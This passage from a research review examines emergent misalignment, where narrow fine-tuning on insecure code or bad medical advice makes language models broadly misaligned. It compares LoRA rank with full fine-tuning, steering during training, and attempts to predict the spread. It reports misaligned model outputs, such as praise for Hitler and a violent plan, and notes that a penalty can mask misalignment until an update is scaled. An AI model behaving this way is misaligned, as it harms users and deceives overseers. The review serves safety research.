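The evidence for the peak is not very strong, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks, which we wouldn't expect if limited rank were the only cause. Cundy didn't have enough memory for full fine-tuning, and had to store the weights at 4-bit precision above rank 192.

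The scoring could also have produced some of the decline at high ranks. Models that learned the task better answered more questions with code, even questions that had nothing to do with programming. The judge tended to rate these answers as incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so a model could appear less misaligned because it answered in code more often.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same code

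Drake and Eberstadt made the comparison with full fine-tuning that Cundy could not. They trained the general version of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA and, separately, full fine-tuning. They kept the data, prompt format, starting weights, batch size and number of steps the same. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected.

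Over four seeds, 3.41% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% for full fine-tuning. The base model also had a higher rate with LoRA, 1.84% compared with 0.06%, so the difference doesn't depend on instruction training. But the LoRA result varied a lot between seeds. The four rates were 5.1%, 5.5%, 2.9% and 0.1%, and the last was no higher than the rate after training on secure code.

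The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning persisted when Drake and Eberstadt trained both with the same software and learning rate. LoRA gave 3.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning. The rate for full fine-tuning stayed below 1% at five different settings.

But part of the tenfold gap arises because the fully fine-tuned model often answered in code, where misalignment could not show. In one run, it gave 702 of its 800 answers in code and only 87 in coherent prose. When trained at a lower learning rate, the model gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned, compared with 6.1% for a LoRA model. Among coherent prose answers, the gap is therefore closer to fourfold.

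Drake and Eberstadt also measured how much each weight update writes along their misalignment direction. If $\hat p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $d$ is the width of the residual stream, the measure is

$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat p^\top \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 / d}$$

The numerator is the part of the update that writes along $\hat p$. The denominator is the average part along a random direction, so a score of 1 is what we would expect by chance. With $d = 5{,}120$, an update that wrote only along $\hat p$ would score 5,120.

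LoRA on insecure code scored 3.68, LoRA on secure code 1.71, and full fine-tuning about 1.4 on either. LoRA's update therefore lay along this direction more than chance would predict, mostly when the code was insecure. But a score of 3.68 means that only 0.07% (3.68/5,120) of the update's squared size lay along the direction. Drake and Eberstadt also estimated the direction from misaligned LoRA models, which may favour LoRA. When they repeated the measurement with a persona vector built without any misaligned model, every score was between 1.04 and 1.49, contrary to their prediction. The evidence is therefore stronger for the behavioural difference between the methods than for the claim that LoRA builds its update along an existing misalignment direction.

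### Rank, or how far training went?

In LoRA fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Each rank had only one run in this comparison, and the rate at rank 32 ranged from 0.1% to 5.5% across seeds. Only the rate at rank 1 clearly stands out, so the trend supports the hypothesis less strongly than it first appears to.

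Rank also affects how much a model learns in a fixed number of training steps. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt trained updates of rank 1 and rank 64 at three learning rates each. The table lists the six runs by final training loss, from highest (least learned) to lowest.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
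| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

At the lowest learning rate the order of the ranks reverses, because the rank-one adapter learned nothing. In the last column, misalignment rises and then falls as the loss goes down. The six runs would fit an explanation in which a model first learns a broad tendency and then, with more training, replaces it with the narrow skill. But every rank-64 run reached a lower loss than every rank-one run, so these data can't separate that explanation from an effect of rank. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as a combined effect of rank and learning rate.

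The extent of training can't be the whole explanation either. Full fine-tuning ended with a loss of 0.20 to 0.22, about the same as the rank-one run with 10.4% misalignment, but produced almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also checked a fully fine-tuned model at eight points during training. Its misalignment never rose above 0.75%, so it didn't pass through a broad phase first. The rank-32 model also fits this explanation poorly, because its loss was at least as low as that of the middle rank-64 run, but about twice as much of its prose was misaligned.

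The two rank studies disagree about where misalignment peaks. Cundy found little at the lowest ranks and the most near rank 50, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. Cundy used the version of the model specialised for code, which may explain the difference. Or Cundy's low-rank models may not have trained far enough, like the rank-1 run at the lowest learning rate. Settling this would require tuning the learning rate separately for each rank and repeating each run with several seeds.

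The small number of test questions makes such disagreements more likely. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the same eight questions, which hardly changes the meaning. In four misaligned models, the harmfulness scores for different versions of a question spanned an average of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A difference of a few percentage points between two ranks could easily depend on the wording.

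The pattern also disappears in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where misalignment after training on insecure code stayed at about 2% or below at every rank Drake and Eberstadt tried.

### Where more rank means more misalignment

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For this comparison, they trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights at ranks 4, 16 and 128, on datasets covering sycophancy, insecure code and bad medical advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

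| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| Average | 7% | 23% | 29% |

Each combination again had only one seed, but the rise from rank 4 to rank 16 appears in all four models. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, saw a similar rise in Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text. They trained it on racist remarks about photographs of faces and tested it on unrelated pictures. An automated judge rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100, and the average score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. On questions without pictures, the rank-8 model scored about 1 and the rank-128 model scored 41.

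These trends are compatible with the fall that Drake and Eberstadt found. Nghiem and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, for two passes, so their low-rank models may have learned less, and they may have seen only the rising part of a curve that later falls. But if the curve falls at higher capacity, full fine-tuning should have brought misalignment down again, and it did not. They fully fine-tuned the same four models on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice. In each of the 24 runs, 17% to 37% of answers were misaligned. Qwen2.5 7B, which had reached 12% to 18% with LoRA on the professional advice, reached 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning. In this model, limited rank seems to have reduced misalignment.

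They also tracked how training moved each model's activations along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The movement under full fine-tuning closely matched that under LoRA, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 on the harmful data. This suggests that both methods change the same traits. It's weaker evidence that both methods cause misalignment through the same mechanism, because harmless mathematics training moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as harmful training, though not as far.

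### Bad advice spreads under full fine-tuning too

Drake and Eberstadt found the same thing in their own model when they changed the data. The table shows one seed of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

The fine-tuning method made a large difference for insecure code and hardly any for bad medical advice. The paper also reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues had found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning on harmful text in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B. The near-absence of misalignment after full fine-tuning on insecure code therefore looks unusual.

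The update behind the medical result was not effectively low in rank. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest few directions of the full fine-tuning update and tested the model again. Misalignment rose gradually as they kept more directions and levelled off near the full 22%. If a single broad direction in the weights had caused the misalignment, keeping one or a few directions should have been enough to reproduce it.

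They then tried to stop the misalignment by interfering with training. While the model trained on bad medical advice, they subtracted the misalignment direction from its activations, and they removed this steering before the test. Misalignment went up:

| Model | No steering | Steered away from misalignment | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
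| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in all three seeds at both sizes. A likely reason is that if something keeps pushing the model away from a trait that helps it fit the data, training can strengthen the trait to cancel the push. The extra strength remains once the push is gone. Chen and colleagues had used the reverse of this method as a defence. They added the persona vector during training so that the model could fit the data without learning as much of the trait.

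This seems to conflict with the experiment in which the same researchers removed a misalignment direction during LoRA training on insecure code and misalignment fell. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removal works when the trait is a shortcut to a distant task such as coding, and backfires when the trait is part of a more distributed solution. But the interventions also differed. In the coding experiment, the researchers deleted whatever the model wrote along the direction, so writing more of it had no effect. In the medical experiment, they subtracted a fixed amount, which the model could cancel by writing more. That difference alone might explain the opposite results, even if the choice between code and medicine didn't matter. Nobody seems to have tried both interventions on the same data.

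Drake and Eberstadt steered the model towards misalignment during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the rate of misalignment stayed at 0.5%. They conclude that pushing a model along the misalignment direction can't install broad misalignment. But by the logic of Chen and colleagues' defence, steering a model towards a trait during training should make it less likely to learn that trait, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion.

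### A shortcut that some models don't need

To explain both results, Drake and Eberstadt propose that how broadly misalignment spreads depends on the training method's capacity and on how close the training task is to broad misalignment inside the model. Giving bad medical advice is close to being a bad character in general, so a model that learns it becomes broadly misaligned under either method. Insecure code is further away, so the model learns to write it directly if the method has enough capacity, and otherwise adopts the bad character.

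They looked for this fallback in the training loss. Before any fine-tuning, they shifted the instruct model's activations slightly towards the misalignment direction and measured how quickly its loss on insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, so the shift made insecure code easier to predict, while a shift in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was about −0.004, as one would expect if the model had learned the task another way. But the initial slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit had little to do with whether the code was harmful.

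The part of the proposal about distance is also hard to establish. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely distinguished medical advice from code, and they present this part as an intuition rather than a measured cause.

Alternatively, full fine-tuning may cause less broad misalignment because it changes the weights by a different amount. This was tested by penalising the distance of the weights from their starting values. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every strength of the penalty, so making the update smaller didn't make the effect broad. The test is not very informative, though, because even the mildest penalty cut the share of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, which means the model hadn't learned the narrow task and had little to generalise from.

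### A rank-one update can be narrow

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice didn't confine the bad behavior to medicine. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects, which prevents the spread in the simple example with $m$ and $c$, didn't help much. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 eliminated the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

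What worked was a direct penalty on changes elsewhere:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on bad medical advice. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities on other subjects have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

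A rank-32 adapter, a rank-one adapter and even a single fixed vector, each applied at one layer of a 48-layer model, could make the model's medical advice worse with little effect on anything else. Low rank therefore doesn't force an update to be broad. The model adds the fixed vector whatever the subject, so the vector itself can't detect a medical question. The model must contain a direction that mainly affects its medical advice.

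Training still preferred the general solution when nothing stopped it, and the researchers compared the two solutions in three ways. They scaled each trained update up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The general update reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually did so at a smaller size. They also replaced part of each update $x$ with noise,

$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$$

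where $y$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $\epsilon$ sets the proportion of noise. For the same $\epsilon$, the narrow solution lost more of its performance. Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and trained further. The models became broadly misaligned again.

For this reason, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a fragile defence. The penalty can also hide misalignment. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the same update.

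It may seem odd that a model does better on medical questions by being bad at everything. One explanation the researchers have suggested, without testing it, is that the training loss punishes rare confident mistakes very heavily. Say a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. A narrow model first has to recognise that a question is medical. It gives the bad answer a probability of 0.65 when it succeeds, but 0.01 in the 5% of cases where it fails. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.618, but its loss is

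$$-0.95 \ln 0.65 - 0.05 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.64$$

A capable model would probably miss medical questions much less often than this. It might still be unsure about borderline cases, such as a question about jaw pain, and any hedging carries some penalty.

The comparison of losses is also biased against the narrow models. They were trained with an extra penalty, which would normally make any model fit its main data less well, and the researchers may have missed a better narrow solution. The return to broad misalignment avoids this problem, because by then the penalty was gone and the model could have settled on any nearby narrow solution.

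The preference for the general solution appeared at rank 32 as well as at rank one, so it doesn't require a very low rank. Rank did matter in one experiment with many training passes over a handful of examples. The rank-one adapter stayed narrow with about four examples and sometimes became broadly misaligned with five. At rank 32, a model could train on 15 to 25 examples and remain narrow. A lower rank may therefore make a model generalise from less data, even if both adapters reach the general solution with a full dataset.

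### The same rank with different data

Two datasets often have different effects at the same rank, which we wouldn't expect if rank were the main cause of the breadth. Nghiem and colleagues paired 1,000 questions about extreme sports with either reckless or safety-conscious answers and trained the same four models on each version. Models trained on the reckless answers were misaligned 7% to 26% of the time, and those trained on the safe answers at most 0.5%. Training on the safe answers still moved the activations of Llama and Qwen at least about two thirds as far as training on the reckless ones, so the amount of change doesn't explain the difference.

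In their main LoRA setup, Drake and Eberstadt added text to the prompt that presented the insecure code as something the user had requested for a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from about 5% to zero in each of three seeds, even though the rank and the code stayed the same. Weaker learning may explain part of the fall, since the share of insecure code in a coding test also fell, from about 27% to 10%. The result matches that of Betley and colleagues' educational control, which had failed to reproduce in Nadaf's model.

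Harmful datasets also differ in how much misalignment they cause when the rank of the update isn't limited. After full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment averaged 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, 6.4% for extreme sports and 0.1% for insecure code. This order doesn't match how openly harmful the text is. When Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for explicit harm, extreme sports ranked first and medical advice third.

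How far misalignment spreads may depend more on the task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained LoRA models on harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12. Misalignment usually spread easily between subjects, but less easily between tasks. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. In small transformers trained on an artificial language, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned well. This fits the idea that breadth depends on what the model learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning.

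Even minor features of the data can change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training caused misalignment whether the researchers used one adapter or adapters throughout the model, and a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once. This quick reversal depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

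Rank therefore explains some of how broadly training on a narrow dataset affects a model's behaviour, and for insecure code in one 32-billion-weight model it may determine whether the effect spreads at all. Raising the rank increases the spread in some models and datasets and reduces it in others. Training seems to favour a broad solution because the model represents general bad behaviour in a way that lets it fit harmful answers with a small change, and because the data do little to confine that behaviour to one subject.

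## Could the spread have been predicted before training?

Researchers worked out why training favours a broad solution only after they knew that it did. The explanation's value depends partly on whether anyone could have used it to predict the spread. So it matters what researchers expected before Betley and colleagues published their results in February 2025, and whether measurements on a model before fine-tuning can forecast its behaviour afterwards.

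### What researchers expected

By 2023, researchers had warned that fine-tuning could undo safety training. Jain and colleagues, who ran the wrapper experiments, suggested that if safety training only adds a wrapper, fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove it. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that harmful training data made chat models misaligned, and that even harmless data weakened their safety somewhat.

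Both warnings are about a model losing its refusals, so they predict harmful answers only for people who ask for them. The loss should also depend on how much fine-tuning disturbs the model, not on whether the training data is malicious, so training on secure code should weaken refusals about as much as training on insecure code.

Neither expectation fits what happened. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models behaved differently from jailbroken models, which accept harmful requests, and that training on secure code didn't cause the broad misbehaviour. In an example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but with a plan to confront the person with a gun after training on insecure code. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, the paper subtracts the secure-code model's misalignment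 from the insecure-code model's.

Losing safety training could still explain the new character if, as Giordani argued, the loss brought back the base model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using a judge that rated each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The table gives each version's average score on five of Betley and colleagues' questions.

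| Subject of the question | Base model | Instruct model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| The model's one wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Making a quick buck | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

The fine-tuned model was more harmful than the base model on the first three questions and much less harmful on the other two (first and last columns). Their scores should have been similar if fine-tuning had only removed the safety training. The comparison is rough, because base models don't follow instructions well and the scores varied a lot between answers. Across models and datasets, the base model's score on a question correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with the fine-tuned model's.

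### The survey, and the people who weren't surprised

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether this was true.

Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know what they had found. According to Evans's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers read a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI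 personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans later called it "a little survey" and said he wasn't aware of any earlier theory or argument that predicted this kind of generalisation.

Mixing the real results with invented ones was sensible because it kept hindsight from influencing the respondents. But praise for Hitler would surprise even someone who expected a model trained on insecure code to become somewhat worse in general. So the survey is better evidence that nobody expected such an extreme result than that nobody expected any spread.

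After publication, many people said the result was obvious. Mowshowitz doubts that most of them had expected it, and the more careful reactions he collected support this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he wouldn't have predicted it. Colin Fraser, another commentator, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably, but not that the model would take on a consistent bad character, and was surprised too. The commentator roon came closer to the later explanation, saying it had been clear that chatbots draw on characters from pretraining, but was still surprised by how far the effect of writing bad code had spread.

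The writer Gwern asked whether this was finally hard evidence for the "Waluigi effect", a 2023 conjecture that training a chatbot to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. Of these ideas, it probably comes closest to a prediction, but it doesn't imply that insecure code would do this. Mowshowitz also doubts that the models were simply reversing their earlier training. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers such as 666 and 911 also caused some misalignment, and safety training had presumably never taught the model to avoid those numbers.

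### Explanations that fit too easily

Evans's own explanation, offered with some caution, is close to the inference account. He suggests that an assistant who is malicious only when writing Python code would be a stranger character, and rarer in the pretraining data, than a generally bad one.

This is plausible, but researchers could have used findings from before 2025 to explain the opposite result just as well. If GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same, they could have cited the localised wrappers in small models, or the safety training update that acts almost only on unsafe requests. Mowshowitz similarly points out that the refusal direction is consistent with emergent misalignment but doesn't imply that a model trained on malicious code will start praising dictators.

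People made more useful predictions in the days after the discovery, before many of the follow-up experiments had been done. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, listed open questions, including whether the effect would appear in base models or under full fine-tuning. One commenter argued that a model already has a simple tendency to do what it understands as good, and that reversing this tendency is easier than learning one specific bad skill. They therefore expected broad misalignment to be strongest at low LoRA ranks, and hoped to produce it at rank one.

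Rank one did turn out to be enough. The predicted trend appeared when Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code, but Nghiem and colleagues found the opposite trend in smaller models on other data. Mowshowitz also asked Claude 3.7 for predictions. It gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model, and Drake and Eberstadt's experiments later showed that it did. So reasoning about existing traits can produce correct predictions, though the people who made these already knew the main result.

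### What the first training step reveals

Nadaf tested whether the effect is visible at the very start of training. For each question $i$ in a test set, he took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer and computed a margin $M_i$, the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. A rising margin means that the model is moving towards the misaligned answer. He then calculated how the first update of fine-tuning would change the margin:

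$$R_i = \nabla M_i \cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and each gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The sign appears because the first step of Adam, the standard training algorithm, moves every weight up or down by the same amount. For example, suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its loss is $(0.3, -2)$. The first step is then $(-1, 1)$. If the gradient of the margin is $(0.1, 0.4)$, then $R_i = -0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3$, so the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

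Nadaf calculated this for 75 groups of questions, then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins again at six points, up to step 375. The first-step values correlated with the later changes at 0.77 to 0.80, so they accounted for about 60% of the variation between groups. The correlation was as strong at step 20 as at the end.

Most of this forecast's accuracy has little to do with the training data. Some questions have margins that move easily whatever the model trains on, and others have margins that hardly move. The first-step values for insecure code and for the educational version of the same code correlated at 0.99 across the groups. The values for insecure code were higher in 69% of the groups, but only by about 7% of the amount the two had in common.

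The method does poorly at comparing datasets. By cosine similarity, which ignores size, the first step scored 0.0192 on insecure code, 0.0233 on harmless chat, and 0.0316 on insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed. All of these are far above the score for a random direction, but ranking the datasets this way would have made harmless chat look more dangerous than insecure code. The small difference between insecure and educational code didn't predict behaviour either, since the educational version led to at least as many misaligned answers in this model.

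### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how harmful a model's answer to each question would be, using only activations from before the narrow fine-tuning. They ran each question through the original model and recorded its activation vector $a_i$ in the last layer. They then measured how strongly it lay along each of 150 random directions $d_j$:

$$(a_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

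This gives 150 numbers per question. A regression used these numbers to predict the average harmlessness score of the fine-tuned model's answers. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the predictions explained on held-out questions. The two values in each cell come from averaging activations over the whole prompt and from using only the last token.

| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Base model's activations | Instruct model's activations |
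|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.39 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.22, 0.38 |

In the best case, the method's typical error was 16 points, compared with 24 for always guessing the average. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores, the method explained none of the variation in them, so the result isn't a statistical accident. The base model's activations worked about as well as the instruct model's, which suggests that much of the relevant information about a question is present after pretraining.

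But this method is only partly a forecast. The activations come from before fine-tuning, but the regression must be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer would have to train the model and test it on hundreds of questions before using the method to predict the rest. The method may also partly detect which questions invite a harmful answer from any weakened model. That can't fully explain the results, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because models trained on different data scored differently on the same questions. All three settings used LoRA on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

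Once training has started, the training loss also helps predict the spread. For risky financial advice, Zhang and colleagues tried 29 ways of varying the learning rate and found none that gave better alignment at a similar or lower loss. On the 320 questions about harm, the correlation between the training loss and the average alignment score was 0.84, so runs that had learned the risky advice more thoroughly tended to score lower on alignment on those questions. This may not hold for other data. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, the runs with the lowest loss had little misalignment.

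### Predicting which datasets are dangerous

A developer would mostly want to know whether a dataset is safe before training on it. Drake and Eberstadt came closest to measuring this inside a model. They compared how steeply the training loss changes along the misalignment direction for each dataset, the same measure they had used to look for LoRA's shortcut. In Qwen2.5-32B, the size of the slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for risky financial advice and 0.150 for bad medical advice. The datasets' misalignment rates after full fine-tuning followed the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

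However, the four slopes come from models already trained on each dataset, so they aren't forecasts. A model that has become broadly misaligned may well rely more on the misalignment direction. Before training, Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope only for insecure and secure code, and the two were fairly similar. Insecure code also caused far more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and a slope measured before training can't predict that difference because both methods start from the same model.

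The measure also gave only a weak signal for bad medical advice in Qwen2.5-7B, although full fine-tuning on that advice made the model broadly misaligned. The researchers call their ranking tentative. Their wider account made one correct prediction, that bad medical advice would also cause broad misalignment in the 32-billion-weight model when fine-tuned with LoRA. This was a safe prediction, because others had already seen it happen in a smaller Qwen model.

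Judging a dataset by its content also has problems. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on the 1,000 web documents that most strongly activated a feature, that feature grew stronger in 21 of 23 cases, so they could predict the change inside a model quite well. The change in behaviour was harder to predict, because these human-written documents caused little coherent misalignment, while machine-written versions caused more.

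Gemma 3 27B gave 10.4% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on machine-written versions of the selected documents, compared with 4.0% for machine-written versions of random documents. The documents' content therefore helped predict the spread, but only when the data was in a suitable form.

Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text had caused emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues seem to have found one. They collected human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and made two datasets, one of the most upvoted answers and one of the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either one caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Few people would have flagged the upvoted answers as dangerous. Some of their effect may be the ordinary weakening of safety that Qi and colleagues had described.

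Other researchers have tried to forecast outcomes without measuring the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A forecaster must estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. The paper's own forecaster does well above chance without running the model. But the benchmark provides known outcomes to learn from, which nobody had before 2025. Predicting a significant increase in one failure on a multiple-choice test is also easier than predicting the full range of a model's behaviour.

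*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gave Claude the harder task of predicting how fine-tuning a model to show more or less of one trait would change its other traits. Claude's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.21 to 0.35 with the results. Giving it a theoretical framework to reason with didn't clearly help, which is some reason to doubt explanations that seem convincing afterwards. The results of the same fine-tuning on other models were a better guide than Claude's predictions. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself also only weakly matched how its traits changed.

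### Will the forecast hold for another model?

Soon after the discovery, the commentator Janus predicted that stronger models would show a stronger effect. Evans later said that insecure code does misalign stronger models more reliably. He thinks this is partly because a model has to detect both the security flaw and the fact that the user never asked for it before it can recognise the answer as malicious. Drake and Eberstadt report that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that misalignment increased with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

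Model size alone is a poor predictor of the spread, though. Betley and colleagues misaligned a Qwen model by training it on insecure code, but they found no emergent misalignment in brief tests of Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twice as large, trained on the same code. Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma 2 27B on insecure code and roughly doubled how often it wrote such code, to about 21%. But only 1.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, a borderline increase.

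A forecast based only on the training data and the starting model can at best give a likely range for how misaligned the model will become. According to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, models trained identically except for the random seed can end up misaligned to different degrees. Even an accurate forecast of the misalignment rate would not show what kind of harm to expect, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

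A developer fine-tuning a new model can probably guess which questions are most at risk, and has good reason to avoid large datasets of bad advice. But they couldn't have used any of these measurements to predict, before training, whether training on insecure code would change the model's character or only the code it writes.
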